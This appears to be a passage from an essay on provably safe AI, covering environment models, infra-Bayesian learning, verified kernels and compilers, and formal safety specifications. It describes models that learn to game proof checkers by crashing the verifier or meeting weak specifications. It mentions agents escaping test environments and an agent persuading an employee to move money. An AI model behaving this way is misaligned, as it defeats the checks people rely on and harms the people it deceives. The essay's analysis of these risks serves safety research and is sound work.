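| Inflow that the model allows | Does it include the cloudburst? | Can anyone prove that the tank is safe? |
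|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 litres a minute | No | Yes |
| Up to 50 litres a minute | No | Yes |
| Up to 60 litres a minute | Yes | No |
| Any amount | Yes | No |
| Up to 30 litres a minute, plus cloudbursts of up to 60 that last at most half an hour, with at least an hour between them | Yes, if it is short enough | Yes |

No single limit on the inflow works, because any limit high enough to include the cloudburst also allows it to last forever.

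The last row succeeds by using more knowledge about storms. In the worst case, a cloudburst begins just after a reading slightly below 60 cm. The pump is off for the next two minutes, and the level rises by 12 cm to just under 72. The pump then runs for the remaining 28 minutes while the level rises by at most 1 cm a minute, so it stays below 100. Once the cloudburst ends, the level falls by at least 2 cm a minute and is back to 60 within about 20 minutes, well before the next storm. The theorem now depends on a claim about how long storms last, which somebody has to get from weather records, and a 45-minute cloudburst could still flood the floor.

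The same thing happens with self-driving cars. If the model lets other cars do anything physically possible, the verifier will find a crash for every design, because another driver can always swerve into the car at the last moment. Engineers therefore have to exclude some things that drivers could do but rarely would, and the theorem no longer covers those.

For a general-purpose AI system the conflict is much worse. Suppose the system can send messages over the internet, and its designers' model allows any response from the people and computers that receive them. The model then includes a world in which somebody has connected a weapon to a server that fires it on receiving the letter A. No system that ever sends an A is provably safe in this model, and similar worlds exist for every other message. Over-approximation saves the designers from having to describe everything, but to prove anything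 useful they still have to exclude nearly all such worlds, and each exclusion is a claim about people and machines that might be false.

### Models of inputs and outputs only

An interface model can avoid such claims about the outside world. For a program that reads text, the model might be "any text of up to a million characters". Hostile users and unknown physics can affect the program only through the text it receives, so a proof that covers every such text holds wherever the program runs. The waterworks program's proof is close to this, because it holds for any number the planner returns.

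If the model contains only inputs and outputs, the safety specification can refer only to those. It can limit the chemical to 10 litres but cannot require that nobody falls ill, since illness happens beyond the valve. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021), the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy described this as a weakness of the usual theory of reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards. That theory treats an agent as input and output channels, without a physical world, and human values may be impossible to express in those terms.

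An interface model also assumes that the world can affect the system only through its inputs. *Embedded Agency* compares such a system to a video game player, who sees the game only on a screen and acts on it only through a controller. The game cannot change the player's brain. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, points out that a real program runs on hardware that heat, radiation and physical tampering can affect. If a stray particle flips a single bit in the tank controller's memory, a switching level of 60 can become 124. The tank holds only 100 cm of water, so the pump would never start.

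### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

If designers cannot describe the environment, they might let the system learn about it. In one standard approach, Bayesian learning, the system starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each one a probability, and raises the probability of those that predict its observations well. Its predictions will provably come to match what happens if one of the hypotheses is exactly right and starts with a probability above zero, a condition called realizability.

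*Embedded Agency* argues that a reasoner inside its own environment cannot meet this condition in any straightforward way. An exact hypothesis about the environment would have to include an exact model of the reasoner, which would be as big as the reasoner and leave no room for the rest of the world. Kosoy made a related argument to Filan, that a learner has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each must be less complex than the learner. A self-improving system needs some model of itself, so it faces this problem even if the world around it is simple.

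A reader of Gelb's essay questioned whether a learner needs to be able to simulate the truth. Suppose a learner must find out which of two hidden rules assigns a number to any network of points and lines. The first rule gives the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other, and the second gives the size of the largest group in which no two are joined. Both numbers can be extremely hard to calculate for large networks. But the learner can ask about a network of ten points in which every pair is joined. The answer is 10 under the first rule and 1 under the second, so the learner can identify the rule even though it could not run it on large networks.

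The reply under the essay accepted the example but called it mostly immaterial. Outside contrived cases, a class of hypotheses that is practical to learn rarely contains any that are impractical to evaluate. It seems extremely implausible that people could write down a class that is practical to learn and contains an exact description of the real universe. This is a judgment and not a theorem, but it is hard to think of a counterexample that would help anyone build a safe AI system.

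The harm this does depends on how the truth differs from the hypotheses. In Gelb's example, a learner believes it is watching flips of a biased coin and wants to estimate the bias. After *n* flips with *h* heads, it assigns a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to heads on the next flip. If the flips in fact alternate between heads and tails, the estimate settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is a reasonable summary.

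Now suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, 16 heads and so on. After the first 31 flips the learner has seen 21 heads and 10 tails, so it gives heads a probability of two thirds. The next 32 flips are all tails, but it keeps favouring heads for the first 11 of them. By the end of that run it favours tails, and the next 64 flips are heads. Each stretch of wrong predictions is longer than the last, however much data the learner has seen.

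*Embedded Agency* lists several other things that can go wrong without realizability. The learner's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and it may be wrong about what causes what. Its predictions still have a useful guarantee. If a hypothesis starts with a probability of one in a thousand, the learner's total error, on the standard logarithmic measure, can never exceed that hypothesis's by more than about 10 bits. But a safety proof has to cover actions, not just predictions. *Embedded Agency* notes that the existing proofs of good actions for AIXI, a well-known theoretical model of an ideal Bayesian agent, also assume realizability.

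### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed a theory called infra-Bayesianism to deal with this problem. It builds on imprecise probability, an older field in which a set of probabilities can represent uncertainty instead of a single one. For example, someone who knows little about a coin might say only that its chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.45. Uncertainty that no single probability can describe is called Knightian uncertainty.

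In Kosoy's simplest example, the world is an endless sequence of bits, and one hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is zero. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis would also have to give probabilities for the odd-numbered bits, which may follow a pattern too complex for any computer. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of *all* probability distributions in which the even bits are zero, so it puts no constraint on the odd bits. The learner can find out that the hypothesis is true and use it without understanding the odd bits.

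The agent evaluates a plan by its worst case. If Ψ is the set of distributions and f is the reward, the value of the plan is

*E_Ψ[f] = the smallest value of E_μ[f] for any distribution μ in Ψ,*

where E_μ[f] is the average reward under μ. The agent then picks the plan with the highest worst-case value. The tank's environment model fits this scheme, as the set of all distributions over inflows between 0 and 30 litres a minute. A designer who also knew something about typical rainfall could add probabilities for that part and leave the rest open.

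Gelb shows how this can protect an agent from somebody who can predict it. Omega, a very good predictor, has two yes-or-no questions and will ask one of them. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1, so Bob, a Bayesian, expects to gain 5 cents on average and bets. But he has only a one in four chance of being right about both questions, and whenever he is wrong about either, Omega asks him that one. He therefore loses 47.5 cents on average. According to Gelb, Bob can avoid this loss only by adopting odd beliefs about cause and effect, such as that his bet changes the true answer. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, allows for every way in which Omega might choose the question. The worst-case value of any bet is then negative, so she declines.

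Learning is more complicated with sets than with single distributions. If the agent only updates every distribution on what it observes, it may later abandon a plan that it had good reason to adopt. To address this, Kosoy and Appel attach two numbers to each distribution, a weight λ and an offset b, and value a plan at λ · E_μ[f] + b. When an observation rules out a course of events, the value the agent would have received there goes into b. In the predictor's coin toss, for example, b includes the value the agent would have received if the coin had landed the other way. Kosoy told Filan that the theory gives the right answer to problems like this one, which updateless decision theory also handles.

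### What the guarantees say

Appel and Kosoy prove that agents of this general type can learn. In their framework a model M gives, for each action, a set of probability distributions over what may follow. In each round nature may choose any distribution from the set, even as an adversary that remembers everything the agent has done. M counts as true if nature never leaves its sets, so several models can be true at once. Let v be the average reward per round that the best action secures under M if nature does its worst. The agent's regret after T rounds is

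*regret = T · v − the total reward it expects to receive.*

Appel and Kosoy describe an algorithm for worlds divided into T separate episodes, each with H steps, S possible states and A possible actions. Its regret grows no faster than √(H²S³AT), apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Because this bound grows with the square root of T, the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. The guarantee applies to every true model in the class, so in the long run the agent does at least about as well as the most favourable true model allows.

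The bound can take a very long time to become useful. In a toy world with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, where an episode is worth at most 1 point, it brings the average shortfall below 0.1 points after about 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. A world of ten on-off switches has 1,024 states, which raises the figure to about 43 trillion. A real agent might learn much faster than this worst-case bound, but that isn't guaranteed.

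The theorem also assumes that at least one model in the class is true, which is a weaker requirement than realizability. If the agent's models limit the inflow to 30, 40 or 50 litres a minute and 60 litres arrive, every model is false and the guarantee no longer holds. A year of moderate rain cannot rule this out in advance. The theorem further assumes that the set of states is finite and that the agent knows how to calculate its reward. Appel and Kosoy did not try to make the algorithm fast enough to run.

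The most important assumption for safety is that the world consists of episodes. Each episode starts afresh, so no mistake has permanent effects, and the agent can learn which actions are bad by trying them. But on a first critical try, a single mistake could be irreversible. An average over millions of episodes doesn't help in that case, because there might never be a second episode.

### A first experiment

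Until recently, almost all work on infra-Bayesianism was theoretical. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian agent. It handles only small problems in which the agent's choices don't change the situation.

In the most informative test, the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. One pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and in a safe world the agent only has to learn which is which. In a risky world, the better machine has a small chance of causing a catastrophe that subtracts 1,000 points. Aryal and colleagues compared the new agent, which gave no probability to the world being risky, with Bayesian agents that did. The figures below are for Bayesian agents that always chose the action with the highest expected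 reward.

| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in risky worlds as a Bayesian agent that already knew the odds, and far better than one with the wrong odds. In mostly safe worlds, its caution lost it a lot of reward. Each choice of the worse machine there loses 0.4 points on average, so a regret of 39.6 means that it chose the worse machine about 99 times. Over-approximation is again the cause, but here it leads to lost reward instead of a missing proof.

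Even the cautious agent had a catastrophe in 4% of the mostly risky runs, because it starts without knowing which machine pays better, and therefore which one is dangerous, and has to play to find out. Its success also depends on its designers anticipating the right kind of danger. Under both of its hypotheses, the lower-paying machine is harmless. If the trap were on that machine instead, the agent's caution would lead it to the catastrophe.

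Another test involved no learning. One machine paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process could change both probabilities at every step. The agent always chose the second machine, which guarantees an average payout rate of at least 0.4. It would keep doing so however long the first machine paid out more often, because an adversary could be making that machine look attractive. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian who treated all the allowed probabilities as equally likely would make the same choice. The infra-Bayesian agent can make it from the limits alone, without that extra assumption.

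### Testing the assumptions before anyone relies on them

Critics of this research doubt that anyone can formalise realistic assumptions about people, who are biased and inconsistent, or that proofs about simple models will tell us much about large neural networks. Defenders answer that a proof may not need a detailed model of human bias if people belong to some broad class of agents with a simple description. This class, an over-approximation of people, would have to be broad enough to include real human behaviour but narrow enough to support a proof. Nobody has yet shown that such a class exists.

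Kosoy has described how she would want to validate the assumptions behind computational superimitation, her research programme's proposal for aligned superintelligence, before anybody builds a superintelligence on them. A critic had worried that very few people understand these assumptions well enough to question them, and that she and Appel might decide by themselves that the specification was right. She replied that the theory would first have to be much more developed. Researchers would then reduce the assumptions to a simple and intuitive core, study their implications in detail, and connect them to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. They would also build scaled-down models and examine their internal workings with tools derived from the theory.

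These checks could expose many errors, but tests on scaled-down models, like tests on other weak systems, cannot show what happens on a first critical try. Kosoy's final condition is that she would go ahead only if waiting for even stronger validation had become infeasible, because other developers were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to agree to a pause. She said her group would support a worldwide moratorium that applied to its own work, but without one it would not commit to waiting for an academic consensus, which she does not expect to ever arrive.

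## What formally verified software has achieved and where its assumptions failed

Engineers who verify ordinary software also have to decide which assumptions to trust before anyone relies on a proof. Since the 2000s they have completed proofs about several programs that people use, and other researchers have attacked and tested the results. Their experience shows what tends to go wrong after a proof is finished.

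Two well-known papers predicted that little would come of this work. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other and use the result. They thought nobody would do that for the proof of a program, which would be enormous and dull. They also thought real programs have very complicated specifications and change too often for proofs to keep up. The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), arguing that a proof can be about an algorithm, which is abstract, but cannot guarantee what a physical machine will do when it runs a program.

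### An operating-system kernel

The kernel of an operating system has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine every other program on the computer. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described what they believed was the first complete correctness proof for a general-purpose kernel. The kernel is small, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

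The proof links three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract is the 4,900-line specification, which states what each operation does but not how. For example, it lets the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, pick any program that is ready. The second description adds the methods, so it has the scheduler search through queues in order of priority. The third is the C code. Klein and colleagues proved that the second description allows everything the C code can do, and that the specification allows everything the second description does. If the assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, and no program can subvert it with a malformed request.

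The environment model over-approximates the behavior of programs running on the kernel by allowing them to do anything to the memory they can access. The theorem therefore covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, 9 of which went into tools that other projects could reuse, and came to 200,000 lines. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, calculated that it would fill about 3,500 printed pages. De Millo and colleagues were right that nobody would read a proof this long, but proof-checking software can verify it.

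Verification also exposed mistakes that ordinary use had missed. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code before the last stage of the proof began in earnest, and verification revealed another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, and many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

The third objection from 1979, that programs change too often, bears most directly on self-improvement. Klein and colleagues recorded what it cost to repair the proof after different changes to the kernel:

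| Change | Effort to make it | Effort to prove the kernel correct again |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation | Small | Small, roughly in proportion to the change |
| New operation that combines existing ones | One day | Under one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Under 5% of the code | About one person-year |

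The last change was expensive because of the way the proof works. It relies on more than 150 invariants, such as "every reference points to an object of the right type", and each must survive everything the kernel can do. The new permissions broke several of them, so the team had to find replacements and prove those for the whole kernel. The cost of a new proof therefore depends less on how many lines change than on how many invariants the change disturbs. A system that rewrites itself could keep such a proof up to date cheaply if its rewrites left the invariants alone, as the water tank's controller does when it moves its switching level within the safe range. A new design for the system would probably need new invariants. (One common kind of change disappears after verification, as Klein and colleagues point out: nobody has to fix bugs in the implementation.)

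In *What the Proofs Assume*, the seL4 developers list what they assume to be correct, including about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, some 1,200 lines that start the kernel, cache management, and the hardware itself. They also assume that no other device, such as a network card, overwrites the kernel by writing directly to memory. In 2009 the list included the compiler, but the team has since removed it for some processors by using automatic tools to prove that the machine code matches the C code. The developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about these assumptions first. They also warn that users may expect behaviour that none of the proved properties covers.

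### A compiler

Most projects must trust a compiler, and a faulty one can turn a correct program into an incorrect one. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, a compiler for a large part of C. Leroy proved that if a program never performs an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of an array, any machine code CompCert produces for it behaves as the program prescribes. The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, about three quarters of them proof. Leroy notes that a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem. An update gate that rejects every change is sound in the same way.

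One step of CompCert has a structure that would suit a self-improving system. A processor has only a few very fast storage slots, and the compiler must assign variables to them so that no two in use at the same time share a slot. Good methods for this are difficult to prove correct, so Leroy instead proved the correctness of a small program that checks each result and stops the compilation if it finds a conflict. Anyone, including an untrusted AI system, could replace the method with a better one, and the proof would still hold.

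Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) put CompCert and other C compilers through a severe test in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, and compiled each program with several compilers. If the compiled versions give different answers, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes generated wrong code without warning.

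Csmith also found bugs in CompCert. They were in the unverified front end, which reads the source text, and in the model of the hardware, according to Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) in *The HACMS program*. None were in the parts that Leroy had proved correct. All the other compilers also had bugs in the middle stages, where they rearrange a program to make it faster. Csmith tested CompCert for about six years of processor time without finding any there. Lipton's blog quoted this result in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), forty years after his critique. CompCert's developers have since repaired and verified the front end.

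Later tests showed less of a difference. John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, tested compilers on a million random programs and found no bugs in CompCert 2.0 and only one in GCC, a widely used unverified compiler. With another million programs, he found none in CompCert 2.1, GCC or Clang, another unverified compiler. Ordinary compilers can evidently become very reliable through testing and repair. Two million random programs are too few to show whether the proof still prevents rarer errors, such as one that affects a single program in a billion.

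### Attacks on verified vehicles

seL4 and CompCert led DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, to fund a larger trial called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). Its vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. DARPA gave professional hackers, the "red team", the source code and six weeks to break in. They succeeded with every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

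Researchers then rewrote the quadcopter's software as about 80,000 lines of what the programme called high-assurance code. They proved that the software never misuses memory and discards any message without valid credentials, and that any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually reaches the motor controller. The red team got another six weeks with full access to the design and could not break in.

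The second round was harder. Few manufacturers can replace all their software, so the researchers added an unverified camera program running on Linux, an ordinary operating system. They used seL4 to separate it from the verified, security-critical code on the same computer, including all the code for communicating with the ground station. A second computer controlled the flight. This time the red team started inside the Linux section with full administrator rights, as if they had already broken in. They fully compromised the camera program, but they could not get out of the Linux section or disturb the flight, even when they attacked from inside the quadcopter in flight. Boeing put similar software on its helicopter, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it flew.

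This is good evidence, but *The HACMS program* is not an independent source, because two of its three authors worked at DARPA. The trials also excluded hardware attacks and attacks that needed physical access. The proof about valid messages does not cover radio jamming, because a jammed message never arrives. And a red team's failure in six weeks is only a test result, so it does not rule out an attack that takes longer.

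The Linux section is the most interesting part for AI safety because the proof held whatever ran there. An AI system could run in such a section, as the planner did in the waterworks example. Developers want the same guarantee from the test environments that AI agents got out of in 2026. But seL4 enforces only the permissions that people configure, so if someone leaves an internet connection open, the kernel will let the system use it.

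### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The most careful study of what goes wrong in verified software is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang et al., 2017). A distributed system is a group of computers that work together as one and should keep working when some crash or messages are lost. The protocols that keep the computers in agreement are notoriously hard to program correctly. The study examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar.

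Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications to identify each system's assumptions, then tried to violate them. They built a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and produced false error reports. They also checked whether a bug in one system, or in similar unverified systems, appeared in the others. In more than eight months they found 16 bugs, none of them in a protocol, although they had looked for protocol errors in particular.

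| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not require the system to carry out a repeated request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build program reported success when the proof software had crashed |
| Interface between verified and unverified code | 11 | Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Protocols | 0 | |

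Nine of the eleven interface bugs made servers crash or stop responding. Most came from false assumptions about the network, the disk or the computer's limits. For example, Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the program sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. If an old message arrived again, it could overwrite newer data. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds whenever the network has the properties they had stated. They were right, but the guarantee still failed users because the environment model E wrongly assumed a reliable network.

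One of the Verdi bugs occurred in code that a tool had generated from the verified source. When a server came back online more than 500,000 requests behind, the server sending it the missing entries crashed because one of its functions ran out of memory. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not account for how much memory the function needed.

IronFleet's specification did not require the system to detect repeated requests, but the programmers had written code to do so anyway, so the omission caused no wrong results. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the system still passed verification. The developers said they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug. In Chapar's specification, a test in an example program checked a condition that the program had just established, so the test could never fail.

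The worst tool bug made IronFleet's build program approve any code, even code that asserted a falsehood. IronFleet's download included incompatible files that crashed the proof software when it started. The build program read only the first line of the proof software's report, and the crash message was on the second.

None of these 16 bugs arose because a proof checker accepted an invalid step. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, which they attribute to redundancy. A verified part fails only if the programmer makes a mistake and another mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it, whereas a single mistake is enough in unverified code. They also looked at a year of bug reports for four mature, unverified distributed systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555 reports, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals for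 the two groups because the unverified systems are much bigger and have many more users.

The study excluded faults in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, so its count of zero for these components is not evidence that they had none.

### Hardware outside the model

Fetzer's objection is strongest for hardware. A proof about a kernel assumes that memory cells keep their contents until a program writes to them. In 2014, five years after the seL4 proof, researchers showed that many ordinary memory chips do not work this way. Repeatedly reading one row of cells can disturb the charge in adjacent rows and flip bits there. A program can therefore change memory it has no permission to access while obeying every rule the kernel enforces.

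Timing is another example, because the proof that seL4 keeps secrets covers leaks through the kernel's stored data but not through timing. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so an operation takes less time if its data is already there. By measuring these differences, one program can sometimes work out what another has been doing, and even recover its passwords. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, the group is working on formal models of timing protection and of further parts of the hardware.

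Engineers could add these effects to their models only after somebody had discovered them. This matters more for a very capable AI system than for a quadcopter, because the AI system might discover the next such effect before its developers do.

The developers of seL4 agree with Fetzer that proof gives no absolute guarantee about the physical world. In *Provably safe systems*, Omohundro and Tegmark answer this kind of objection by proposing to extend the proofs to hardware that provably meets a formal specification and can detect tampering. The proofs would then leave out fewer effects, though a proof about a chip still relies on a model of the chip's physics. Fetzer's argument does not show that proof provides little. The red team knew everything about the quadcopter's software, and the assumptions still held throughout the attack.

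### When machines write the proofs

Few programs have proofs like these because people have had to write them by hand. Each line of C in seL4 needed 23 lines of proof and about half a working day of proof work. AI systems are now quickly reducing the work required.

In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark and colleagues published a benchmark for "vericoding", in which a language model receives a formal specification and has to write both a program and a proof that passes a checker. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages, and general-purpose models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny leaves much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean the model has to supply more of it. On an older Dafny test, in which the model only has to write the proof for an existing program, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.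 Models have improved a great deal since, so these figures are best read as a minimum. But most of the tasks are short exercises, often a single function, and success on separate exercises does not show that a model could find 150 invariants that fit together, as a kernel requires.

If models reach that level, they could also repair a proof after every change to a program, which would answer the 1979 objection that real programs change too often to verify. A self-improving system could then produce a proof with each rewrite, at least for the ordinary code around its neural network.

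A proof checker would catch a model's mistakes in the proof, but it cannot catch a mistake in the specification. If the specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A human programmer would sort the list anyway, knowing what sorting is for. A model trained to satisfy the checker gets the same reward for either program, and the one that returns an empty list is easier to write. To rule this out, the specification must also require that the output contain exactly the items in the input.

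This weakens the redundancy that protected IronFleet. Its incomplete specification did no harm because the people who wrote the program had the good sense to include code for repeated requests anyway. Nothing in the specification would lead a model working from it alone to include that code, and omitting it would make the program shorter and faster. If the model did omit it, the gap in the specification would become a bug in the system.

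Faults in the tools become more dangerous for the same reason. Fonseca and colleagues remark that a verifier's correctness matters even more if the programmer is an adversary. A human who crashed IronFleet's proof software would probably notice something was wrong, but a model that crashed it during training would be rewarded for a "verified" program and would learn to do it again. Developers can reduce this risk by passing every finished proof to a second, simpler checker, and by regularly submitting false statements to make sure the tools reject them.

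AI can help to test specifications too. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that damages a program at random and checks whether the proof still goes through. If it does, the specification may have a gap. For three functions in IronFleet, the tool needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to reproduce the gap they already knew about. A model that understood the code could probably make better choices about what to damage. But this method only finds things the program does that the specification doesn't require, so it cannot find a requirement that nobody thought of.

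Models can also write specifications, though the evidence is less encouraging. In VERINA, a 2025 benchmark of 189 small tasks in Lean, the best model wrote a specification that was neither too weak nor too strong only about half the time. It found fewer than one in twenty of the proofs on the first attempt, so proofs were much harder for models at the time. Progress on proofs is easier, however, because a checker can mark every attempt, while marking a specification requires knowing what people wanted. People will therefore still have to read the specifications, and CRA's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) acknowledges that reviewers can make serious mistakes even when verification leaves them much less to read.

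Assumptions about the environment have the same problem. Antithesis, a company that sells testing software, recently published *finding bugs in raft implementations*, an article about Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. The article argues that even with a sound, verified design, a program written by a human or a language model will be only as reliable as its author's assumptions. Antithesis has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the bugs in Verdi support it.

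### From a kernel to a learning system

The developers of seL4 and CompCert wrote the code and the proof together, rather than proving a finished program correct, and chose designs that would keep the proof manageable. In seL4, for example, Klein and colleagues avoided several common features of C and allowed interruptions only at a few chosen points. Fisher and colleagues conclude from eight such projects that engineers should not try to verify existing code, because they then have to work out why it is correct. A trained neural network is an extreme case of existing code, because nobody chose its billions of weights with a proof in mind or can say what most of them are for.

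The CompCert compiler took about 3 person-years, and the proof specific to the seL4 kernel took 11. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The first is that a compiler consists of separate stages that people can verify one at a time, whereas the parts of a kernel depend on each other. The second is that a compiler's specification is easy to state, since it only has to preserve the meaning of the program, whereas a kernel needs thousands of lines of specification. A large language model is harder to verify on both counts, because it has no stages with separate specifications and nobody has written a specification for the whole. Researchers can prove some narrower properties of neural networks, but with quite different methods.

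The seL4 kernel also accepts only a fixed list of requests and controls memory and devices inside one computer, so its specification never has to mention people. If an AI agent running on seL4 has permission to send e-mail and uses it to persuade an employee to transfer money, the kernel has still met its specification.

Verified software is more useful for isolating a learning system than as a model for verifying one. A fixed update gate works only if the system cannot reach the gate's code or proof checker, and seL4 is the best existing example of a barrier that could ensure this. Engineers could run the gate in one section of memory and the self-improving system in another, as the HACMS researchers did with the security-critical code and the camera program. The system could then rewrite itself repeatedly but could not rewrite the gate. Somebody would still have to specify what the gate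 should reject.

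## Stating formally what counts as safe

A gate meant to reject unsafe changes needs an environment model E, which describes what can happen, and a separate safety specification Φ, which describes what is acceptable. Errors in the two are found in different ways. A flow meter can show that the water tank's inflow limit, which is part of E, is wrong. The right limits on the tank's level, which are part of Φ, depend on what people want, so no instrument can reveal an error in them. In the case of the forgotten inspection hatch, someone had to see the wet floor and object to it.

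### Four kinds of property

Computer scientists describe a run of a system as an endless sequence of states, σ = s₀s₁s₂…, in which the last state repeats forever if the program stops. They describe a property P as the set of runs that have it. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard definitions of two kinds of property.

P is a **safety property** if every run that breaks it does so at an identifiable moment:

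*if σ is not in P, then for some i, no continuation of the first i states of σ is in P.*

Once the tank has overflowed, nothing later can change the fact that it did. This technical sense of "safety" is narrower than the everyday one, because it covers only things that must never happen.

P is a **liveness property** if it is never too late to satisfy it:

*for every finite run α, there is a continuation β such that αβ is in P.*

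"The pump eventually starts" is a liveness property. However long the pump has been off, it might still start tomorrow. A monitor can therefore detect a broken safety property but never a broken liveness property, as Practical Alloy's *Safety, liveness, and fairness* points out. Adding a deadline, such as "the pump starts within two minutes", turns a liveness property into a safety property.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single runs combines one safety property with one liveness property. Engineers usually need both parts. A system that does nothing satisfies every safety property that restricts only the system's own actions. According to the newsletter Computer Things, it satisfies every safety property, but a tank controller that does nothing lets the tank overflow.

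A **probability bound** concerns many possible runs at once:

*for every probability distribution μ that E allows, μ(failure within time T) ≤ p.*

In words, the chance of failure within the stated time is at most p, whichever of the allowed distributions is the true one. A single run can't show whether the bound holds. A power grid with at most a one in a thousand chance of failing each year may still fail in its first year. Supporting that bound with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 3,000 years without a failure.

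**Counterfactual harm** compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If U measures how well off a person is, then

*harm = max(0, U(if the system had done nothing) − U(what happened)).*

A specification might require the average harm a system causes to stay below some limit, where the system harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been had it done nothing. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) describes this as the most widely accepted definition of harm, but recommends comparing the outcome with that of a default action or policy that somebody chooses for the situation, rather than with that of doing nothing.

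Whether a controller counts as harmful depends on the baseline chosen for comparison. Suppose 1,000 litres would flood the floor with no controller, and a badly designed controller lets 400 litres through. It does no harm compared with having no controller, but a lot of harm compared with an ordinary working controller, which would have kept the floor dry.

Backup causes are another difficulty. Suppose a system poisons a town's water on a day when a leaking factory would have poisoned it anyway. Nobody would have been better off if the system had done nothing, so the formula gives zero harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) addresses such cases by using a formal causal model to determine what an event actually caused, and by checking whether the person ended up worse off than in a contrasting outcome. It also adds a default level of well-being. Somebody still has to choose that level and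 write the causal model.

### How much of the world a specification mentions

Specifications become harder to check as they mention more of the world:

| Specification | What it mentions | What a proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| The program never uses memory outside its own section | The program | A model of the program and the machine that runs it |
| The program never outputs anything on a fixed list | The program's outputs | The same, and the list |
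| The chance of a grid failure is at most one in a thousand a year | Power stations, cables, weather, customers | A model of the grid and what affects it |
| No human dies because of the system | Every person the system could affect | A model of those people, and of what would have happened without the system |

From the third row on, the system's outputs alone don't determine whether it is safe. A command to disconnect a power line may be harmless on a cool night but cause a blackout on a hot afternoon. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper on AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, also distinguishes specifications that relate inputs to outputs from those that relate inputs to outcomes. It notes that proving that a system meets the second kind requires a world model, the paper's term for E.

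The fourth row is even harder than grid failure, which meters can record, because it depends on what would have happened without the system. No instrument can record that, so even a complete history of the world would not show directly whether somebody died because of the system.

The fourth specification may also forbid things that people want. Suppose a city has 100 road deaths a year, and an AI system that controls the traffic lights reduces this to 60. The new light timings affect when each car reaches each junction, so some of the 60 would probably have lived under the old timings. The system then breaks the specification, even though 40 fewer people die each year. A limit on the expected number of deaths would allow the system, but would also allow one that knowingly sacrifices a few people to save more. Choosing between the two rules is a moral decision that does not depend on E.

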